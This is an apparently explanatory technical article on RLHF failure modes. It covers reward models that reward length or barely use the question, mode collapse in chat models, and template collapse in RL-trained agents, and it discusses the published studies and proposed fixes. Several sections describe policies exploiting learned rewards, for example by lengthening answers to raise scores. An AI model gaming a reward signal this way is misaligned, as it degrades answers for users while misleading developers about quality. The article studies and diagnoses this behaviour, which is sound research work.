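This reward is highest at a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The win rates below show how often simulated judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

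| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight ordinary answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. That 2 per cent is a rough figure because the answers before and after training overlapped little in length. With a drift penalty three times as strong, the shares were 15, 57 and 19 per cent. The high share for Stack may partly reflect a length limit that the starting model's answers had nearly reached.

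The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but length alone doesn't explain its success. On WebGPT it produced answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary RLHF, and they won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave 141 tokens and no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged padding, so the policy learned to be more descriptive as it lengthened its answers toward the target. The judges were also language models, which may have favored longer answers. The experiment therefore shows that this test could not distinguish the learned reward model from one that measures only length, but it doesn't establish that the learned model measured only length.

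The comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. During training, the models' confidence stayed low on most pairs and rose on a small number of easy ones, in which the preferred answer was usually the longer one.

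### When longer is better

A correlation between length and reward doesn't by itself show that a policy has learned only to write more, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words, and Singhal and colleagues agree. Their length bands can't rule out real improvement, because a policy that added useful detail would produce the same pattern.

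When a reward model confidently scored the wrong answer higher, that answer was nearly always the longer one, which suggests that the model gave length too much weight. Singhal and colleagues also balanced the comparisons, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, RLHF with a reward model trained on the balanced comparisons produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. The judges preferred these to ordinary RLHF's answers 57 per cent of the time, so extra length was evidently not what made an answer good there.

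The other two sets give the objection more support. On RLCD, balanced training also produced shorter answers than ordinary RLHF, but they won only 44 per cent of the time. The extra words may have been useful, or the judges may have liked length. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned was apparently length, although balancing also left it with less data.

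A cleaner test changes an answer's wording but keeps its content. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize features such as verbosity, formatting and tone, then compares it with the rejected answer to measure how much the gap between their reward scores changes and whether the ranking flips. This counterfactual test can catch cues other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among these cues.

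### Length penalties and overcorrection

The simplest remedy is to penalize length during RLHF. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, the answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44 per cent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. Other remedies shortened the answers in some settings, but none worked in all three.

A length penalty can work in a modern recipe, though. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. RLHF came last, because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit and a late stage limits the time a policy has to exploit it. By then the model's answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful. The team used an open reward model from the Skywork series and lowered the scores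 of overlong answers. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions judged by a language model, the win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

The results for this stage include no matching run without the penalty, so they don't show how much it contributed. The penalty applied only to answers with a positive raw score. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so which answers met that condition depended partly on where the reward model's training happened to put zero. The prompts came from a dataset whose preferred answers scored −4.23 on average, and answers with scores like that would not have been penalized, however long they were.

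People still tend to choose longer answers. In one large set of comparisons considered by Chang and colleagues, preferred answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. Developers of reward models now curate their data to counter this, sometimes too strongly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured wordy answers, while some newer ones could score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A shorter average answer therefore does not prove that a reward model has stopped relying on length.

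### Grading without the question

One of Singhal and colleagues' remedies added comparisons in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a preferred answer to some other question. Although these comparisons didn't target length, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. Training a reward model to match answers to questions seems to make it rely less on cues, such as length, that it can get from the answer alone.

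In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scores of four reward models depend on the question. These models grade solutions to maths problems and, unlike Bradley–Terry models, estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The researchers removed the question, swapped it with another problem's question, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also removed parts of the solution. For each edit, they recorded the absolute change in score, using 32 solutions per problem.

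Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping questions changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most of the three, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Leaving only the final answer changed the scores more than removing half the steps. The ranking of solutions to the same problem was also most stable when the question was missing.

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of eight solutions. The table gives the average percentage of correct picks across four maths tests. The first two reward models chose from a strong maths model's solutions, and the other two chose from a small general model's solutions.

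| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Questions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama, grades whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, grades step by step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

When scoring answers without the question, the reward models kept roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem.

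However, the last column shows that three of the four reward models do use the question when they have one. Swapping questions wiped out their gain, whereas a model that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions whichever question it received. These three models can probably manage without the question because a written solution tends to repeat the problem's numbers and aims, so removing the question removes little information. The sensitivity to altered numbers is not a fault, since a correct solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one.

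Removing the question therefore shows how much it adds to what the answer already reveals, while swapping it for another shows whether the model compares the question with the answer. The study covers only maths and fairly small graders of correctness, so its results are weak evidence about the Bradley–Terry models that grade open-ended chat.

### The shuffled-question check

Bradley–Terry training can lead a reward model to neglect the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that nearly every pair of answers in a dataset is unique, so the network can reduce its training error by widening the gap between the two answers' scores without using the question. As with robot instructions, the question can help only to the extent that the other inputs don't already reveal it, and two answers about kettles leave little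 doubt about the topic.

The check works on comparisons for which the reward model gives a clear verdict:

1. Score both answers with their own question, and subtract to get the gap.
2. Replace the question with one drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, and compute the gap again.
3. Repeat with several other questions, and average the new gaps.
4. Divide that average by the original gap to find the share that survives.

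Suppose the question is how to descale a kettle, and answer A is longer and more polished than answer B. These invented scores show a reward model that makes little use of the question when it compares them:

| Question given to the reward model | Answer A | Answer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to descale a kettle | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| How to renew a passport | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| A request for a poem about rain | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
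| The product of 17 and 23 | −0.4 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| Who painted *Guernica* | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

The average gap with the wrong questions is (1.7 + 1.5 + 1.8 + 1.4) ÷ 4 = 1.6, which is 80 per cent of the original gap. The model gives A an 88 per cent chance of being the better answer with the right question, and a gap of 1.6 still gives it an 83 per cent chance, even though neither answer addresses a question such as how to renew a passport.

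Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, because A could be more clearly written whatever the topic. A stricter check uses a question that should reverse the ranking, such as a request for a one-line tip on kettles. If A still scores higher by about as much, the reward model's score depends on the answer and not the request.

Mao and colleagues shuffled the questions for an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two datasets that had been part of its training, and the gaps stayed centred on their original values. A later study seems at first to contradict this. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each answer with its own question and with four random ones. In five open reward models, the right question gave the highest score for 88 to 99 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent by chance. When one stock reply replaced every answer, the figure fell to about 20 per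 cent, so the result depends on the match between answer and question.

The kettle example shows how both findings can be true. Answer A's score drops from 5.0 to about 1.0 when the question is wrong, so the reward model clearly responds to the mismatch. But B's score drops by nearly as much, so the gap between the two scores barely changes. RLHF depends mostly on these gaps, because the policy has to learn which of several answers to the same question is best. A tester who looked only at single scores would find nothing wrong with this reward model.

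The Skywork reward model in Amazon's recipe is one of the five, and it matched 99 per cent of answers to the right question. Chang and colleagues still kept instruction-following prompts out of their RLHF stage, because the model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complex constraints. It is much easier to tell that an answer is about kettles than to check that it has exactly four steps and never mentions vinegar.

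### Separating the question's share

The check also suggests a repair. Mao and colleagues split each gap into a question-free part, d, and a question-related remainder. They choose d so that, once it is gone, the two answers are equally likely to win on average over questions:

average over x of 1 / (1 + e^−(gap(x) − d)) = ½

The average gives more weight to questions that could plausibly have produced the two answers. If the four replacement questions in the kettle example had equal weight, d would be 1.6. The method trains the reward model first on pairs with a small question-free part and returns the others to be used later. Mao and colleagues report better accuracy and better chat models than with standard training.

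Two repairs from 2026 build the separation into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the network's internal summary of a question and answer into two parts, and only the first can affect the reward. A small adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, while the summary is trained to make those predictions fail. Another component rebuilds the original summary from both parts, so both must keep some information. The resulting reward models were more accurate on maths and dialogue, and less sensitive to length and flattery.

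This design separates features that predict preferences from those that don't, but a feature can predict preferences without depending on the question. If length predicts preferences in the training data, training favors keeping it in the part that sets the reward. The information bottleneck of Miao and colleagues has the same limitation, because it compresses the summary while keeping what predicts preferences.

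Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, target the question more directly. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer alone. If s is the reconstruction error, an answer that addresses its question closely should have a small s. The reward model then trains on

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected) + k × (s(preferred) − s(rejected)))

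where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and k sets the strength of the correction. When the preferred answer fits the question worse than the rejected one, the extra term makes the loss smaller and the reward model learns less from that pair. When it fits better, the model learns more.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent. When the new reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, it also chose shorter ones that won more often after an adjustment for length. The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a stylistic rewrite of it in 87.7 per cent of cases, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. This is because it measures only whether an answer is on topic, which a bad answer can be.

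The same limit affects safety questions. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon contains little about weapons, so the decoder can rate it as less relevant than a dangerous answer. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off the correction when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set threshold.

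## Chat models that give nearly the same answer every time

RLHF can reduce the variety of a chat model's answers. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* repeats a well-known complaint that ChatGPT seemed unable to produce more than a handful of jokes. If someone asks a preference-trained model many times for a joke, a story or a random US state, a few answers tend to make up most of the replies. The base model, which has only learned to continue text, gives more varied answers. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse because the answers gather around the mode, the most probable answer.

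A model may give the same joke every time it is asked for one about coffee, but its answer still depends on the prompt, because a request for an octopus joke gets a joke about an octopus. In the entropy identity, H(A|S), the variety left once the prompt is known, is low, but the mutual information between prompt and answer can stay high. The policy resembles a lookup table with one entry per request.

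### How much the answers repeat

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early measurement of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and then by RLHF. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from each version. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts lost only a little variety, as one would expect from a model whose output still depends on its input. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, did not change meaningfully.

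In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested finished chat models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored 0.1 to 0.2. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

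Newer models repeat themselves about as much. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. They argue, however, that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed it two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

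Counting ideas avoids the problem of interpreting similarity scores. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. This number is e^H, where H is the entropy in natural units, so the combined answers of all 15 models had an entropy of about 0.9 bits, less than that of a fair coin toss. Time was one of the least varied topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Because both studies sampled finished models, they can't show which training step causes the repetition.

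### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do so too, the reward model learns their taste along with their judgement of quality. Zhang and colleagues express this as

R(x,y) = T(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x)

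where T is the answer's true quality, log is the natural logarithm and α is the weight of familiarity. The starting model's probability π₀ stands in for familiarity, because that model has learned which text is common.

With a drift penalty of weight λ, the RLHF objective for a single prompt is

Σ π(y) [R(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))] = −λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(R(y)/λ))]

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is −λ times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀(y) e^(R(y)/λ). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

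π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(R(y)/λ)

Substituting the reward with its familiarity term gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/λ) × e^(T(y)/λ)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training raises their starting probabilities to a power above one and rescales them. Suppose the starting model chooses among three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice λ, so the power is three. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing by that sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.93 bits, and the chance that two requests get the same joke rises from 38 to 64 per cent.

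To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't establish how much variety the preference removes. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates use log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the reward depended on the per-token average, the power for answers of 100 tokens would be 1 + 0.57/(100λ), or only about 1.06 with λ = 0.1.

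### The drift penalty, the examples and the sampling

Preference training can reduce variety even if raters don't prefer familiar text. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider two answers that the starting model finds equally likely, where 80 per cent of people prefer one of them. The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by log 4, and the best policy favours the popular answer by 4^(1/λ) to 1. With λ = 0.1, a typical value, the model gives the popular answer about 99.9999 per cent of the time.

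Slocum and colleagues blame the drift penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes the model toward one answer and that the penalty only opposes this. The formula supports the second description. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the popular answer, while λ = 1 would reproduce the 80/20 split. But designers can't raise the penalty freely, because it also determines how closely the model stays to its starting point. Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty made summaries of the same post less varied, although according to the formula, staying closer to the more varied starting model should have made them more varied. Actual training may therefore end far from the optimum.

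Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the answers before preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three training routes for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the Think route, the model was first trained to imitate worked solutions from two other models. The Instruct route started from the resulting model and trained it on examples from more sources. Both routes then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much each step changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

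| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

On the Think route, nearly all the loss of variety came from imitation, so a preference for familiar text can't be the main cause. The larger loss during DPO on the Instruct route fits such a preference, but GPT models judged some of the comparisons, so it is a poor test of human taste. Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model more uniform or more varied than its target, depending on the model and data.

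How a program samples text from the model also affects variety. At each token, the program raises the probabilities to the power 1/t, where t is a setting called temperature, and rescales them to sum to 1. For one-token answers, a temperature of ⅓ would narrow the choice exactly as in the three-joke example. But Karouzos and colleagues used the same temperature for every version of Olmo, so the differences between versions must come from training.

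### Where one answer is enough

A model asked for 17 × 23 should give 391 every time. One answer is much better than the rest, so the quality term far outweighs any bias towards familiar text. On GSM8K's word problems, the Think model solved 93 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. Sixteen attempts contained barely more variety of meaning than one, which is fine if the user wants the right number.

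When a user asks a model to pick a US state at random, California is a valid answer, but a model that picks it every time fails the request. A uniform choice among 50 states has 5.6 bits of entropy, while a fixed choice has none. Ordinary RLHF scores each answer separately, so both policies get the same reward if every state earns the same reward. A reward that is well specified for arithmetic can therefore be misspecified for random choices, even if the raters are unbiased.

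Stories are harder to judge. In a creative-writing test, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both the Think and Instruct models, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The training helps someone who wants one good story but may not help someone who wants ten different ones. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

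Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38 per cent of the lost variety was among correct programs, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as formatting rules, 83.4 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers, so by this measure much of it was unrelated to accuracy.

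Variety can also help with problems that have one right answer, because repeating a method that doesn't work won't solve them. Slocum and colleagues found that standard DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, but a more varied model solved more of the hard ones when it could make 128 attempts.

### Getting the variety back

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five answers and their probabilities in one reply, so a typical reply contains a range of answers instead of just one. The table compares this with asking for one answer at a time and asking for a plain list. Each cell gives an automatic score for variety of meaning, as a percentage, followed by the average human rating from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

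| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 1.90 | 18.3 / 2.07 | 21.9 / 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 2.74 | 29.6 / 2.76 | 34.7 / 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 1.83 | 58.8 / 2.93 | 62.5 / 3.01 |

The method raised the automatic score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over single requests, and in a separate comparison it recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produces most of the gain in the automatic scores, and nearly all of it for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when the model was simply asked for all answers, compared with 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

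These results count against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use alone cannot fix the problem. They found that stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not restore variety, but they did not try asking for lists.

The benefit of rewording a single request is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues tried variations such as telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. In the most effective versions, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and many more answers could not be classified.

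Raising the temperature is another easy option, but it acts on each token separately and can ruin a long answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but some turned into strings of non-words.

Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, splits the drift penalty into two parts. One part, with weight λ, favours text that the starting model finds probable. The other, with a separate weight κ, rewards entropy. The best policy becomes

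π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(λ/κ) × e^(R(y)/κ)

Ordinary RLHF is the case κ = λ. If the reward contains the familiarity term, the total exponent on π₀ is (λ + α)/κ, so in the three-joke example κ = 3λ would restore the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A larger κ also makes the policy less sensitive to quality, and quality eventually fell in the experiments. The method was tested on nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. It beat ordinary temperature changes on all nine, and it beat every sampling method tested on six.

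GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, change the reward instead. Equal rewards preserve the starting model's imbalance between two good answers, so their method gives the rarer one a bonus. Two answers a and b become equally likely when

R(a) − R(b) = λ log(π₀(b)/π₀(a))

With λ = 0.1 and no familiarity bias, the joke that starts at 0.2 needs a reward 0.092 higher than the one that starts at 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

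Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, reward a model when its answers as a whole match a known target distribution, such as an even choice among 50 states. This encourages variety, but designers must first decide which categories matter and how often each should occur. The problem persists in open-ended writing. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of collapse in poetry, describes the effect of new training methods so far as minimal.

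## Language-model agents whose reasoning stops depending on the task

A language-model agent acts in steps, for example by moving through a puzzle or a website, and usually writes out some reasoning before each action. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained such agents by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks. The agents' reasoning kept varying from one attempt to the next but became much the same for different tasks, which the researchers call template collapse. This is the reverse of the pattern in chat models that repeat one answer per prompt, since their answers still depend on the prompt.

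Most of the experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and four tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole. In MetaMathQA, it answers maths questions, and in Countdown, it writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers. The reward depends on what the actions achieve, with a small penalty for a badly formatted reply. It does not depend on whether the reasoning is about the task.

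### Four combinations of variety and dependence

Let X be the prompt, meaning everything the agent sees before it reasons, and let Z be the reasoning it writes. The total entropy of the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of I(X;Z), which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, and H(Z|X), which measures how much it varies for a given prompt. The entropy that developers often monitor during training is H(Z|X), which can stay high while I(X;Z) falls towards zero.

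| | Depends on the prompt: high I(X;Z) | Hardly depends on it: low I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for one prompt: high H(Z\|X) | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Nearly fixed for one prompt: low H(Z\|X) | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

An agent in template collapse might write "I should avoid the walls and push the box towards the target" in many different wordings, whatever the board looks like. In low-entropy collapse, it would write the same sentence for every board.

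Collapse can also be partial. Suppose an agent uses a shared template with probability α and otherwise reasons as before. Wang and colleagues prove that the mutual information between its reasoning and the prompt is then at most 1 − α times the original value, so an agent that uses the template half the time loses at least half of that information.

### Matching each text to its prompt

Instead of counting outputs, the detector tests whether a text reveals which prompt it came from:

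1. Take a batch of prompts and several reasoning texts that the agent wrote for each.
2. For every text and every prompt in the batch, compute the probability that the agent would write that text after that prompt.
3. Find the prompt that makes each text most probable.
4. Count how often this is the prompt for which the agent really wrote the text.

If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, the true prompt will rank first among 64 prompts only by chance, 1/64 of the time (1.56 per cent).

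These invented figures illustrate the test for two agents and three puzzles. Each agent wrote one text per puzzle. Each entry is the base-2 logarithm of a text's probability, so the entry closest to zero is the best match.

| Agent and text | After puzzle A | After puzzle B | After puzzle C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, text for A | −20 | −26 | −28 | A |
| First agent, text for B | −27 | −21 | −25 | B |
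| First agent, text for C | −30 | −27 | −22 | C |
| Second agent, text for A | −20.0 | −20.1 | −19.9 | C |
| Second agent, text for B | −21.0 | −20.9 | −21.2 | B |
| Second agent, text for C | −20.5 | −20.3 | −20.4 | B |

The first agent gets three matches out of three, and the second gets one, as expected by chance. An entropy monitor would hardly distinguish them. It averages the logarithms for the true prompts and drops the minus sign, which gives 21 bits for the first agent and 20.4 for the second.

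A finer version of the test measures how much better the true prompt fits than the batch as a whole:

log₂ p(text | true prompt) − log₂ (average of p(text | prompt) over the batch)

For the first agent's text about puzzle A, this comes to 1.56 bits, close to the maximum for three prompts, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. For the second agent's text about A, it is almost exactly zero. The version Wang and colleagues rely on most also divides by the text's length and rescales the result by its recent spread.

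A high score shows that the text contains information from the prompt, but not that the agent reasoned about it. An agent that copied out the board and then added a stock phrase would get a perfect score. An agent that does reason about the task can also get a low score if several prompts in the batch call for the same plan.

### An early warning with a moderate correlation

In agents trained without a remedy, mutual information fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking reply format would not have helped detect this, because some runs with almost perfect formatting had low mutual information.

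Wang and colleagues then compared runs with different training settings. Task success had a moderate rank correlation of +0.39 with their best measure of mutual information, and weak negative correlations of −0.11 to −0.14 with the entropy measures. Mutual information therefore accounts for about 15 per cent (0.39 squared) of the variation in how the runs ranked on task success, and entropy for 1 or 2 per cent.

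### Why similar rewards might erase the input

The proposed cause starts from how the agent learns. Training compares several attempts at the same prompt. If an attempt earns reward R, its advantage A is R minus the average reward for that prompt. The task gradient, which is the part of the update that comes from the reward, is the average of A × s, where s is the change to the network that would make the attempt more likely. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and so is the task gradient. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

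‖task gradient‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) × √E[‖s‖²]

because the average of A² for a prompt x is the variance of its rewards.

Two other terms in the training objective, the drift penalty and the entropy bonus for varied output, apply regardless of the rewards. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the two regularizing terms was about the same in every group. The researchers conclude that the regularizing terms dominate when rewards are similar and, because these terms don't depend on the input, reduce the differences between the model's outputs for different prompts.

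The bound is sound, but the last step is doubtful. The drift penalty compares the agent with the starting model on the same prompt, so it does not ignore the input. An appendix to the study even proves that an agent close enough to its starting model on every prompt has nearly the same mutual information. The entropy bonus is a likelier culprit, since by the entropy identity

change in I(X;Z) = change in H(Z) − change in H(Z|X)

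An entropy bonus directly increases how much the reasoning varies within a task, so the mutual information between task and reasoning falls unless the total variety grows by as much. But in one set of training curves, runs with entropy or drift regularization kept their mutual information while the baseline lost it.

Noise may also be part of the explanation. Some task gradient remained even when reward variance was close to zero, but it carried almost no useful information. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, amplifies this noise because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards.

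A more direct test trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts as ranked by reward variance.

| Prompts used for training | Reward variance | Task success | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4 to 5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 to 4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0 to 0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0 to 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

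Wang and colleagues describe both measures as falling steadily, though success is slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. Because they chose the training prompts, their results are better evidence than a correlation would be that low-variance prompts lead to worse agents whose reasoning depends less on the input. The experiment doesn't show that the regularizing terms caused the decline, since testing that would require repeating it with those terms switched off.

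### Training only on the informative prompts

The remedy is to skip the prompts whose attempts all earn nearly the same reward. At each step, the filter ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest group that accounts for at least 90 per cent of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the filter keeps the first two. In one Sokoban run, it kept 3.2 of 8 prompts on average. Steps also ran 26 to 41 per cent faster because the updates were smaller.

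The table gives the highest success rate during training, as a percentage, without and with the filter. The figures in the first column are parameter counts in billions. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Agent | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
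| 3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| 0.5B, PPO | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| 7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| 3B with image input | 65.0 → 77.0 | 19.5 → 79.0 | not tested | not tested |

Across all 40 comparisons, the success rate rose in 30 and stayed level or fell in 10. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 512 test prompts and has a sampling error of more than a percentage point even at 90 per cent success. The large gains are mostly in Sokoban and the image version of FrozenLake. Their size is also uncertain, since the filtered 3B agent reached 28.9 per cent in Sokoban in this comparison, 23.6 in another and 38 in a third.

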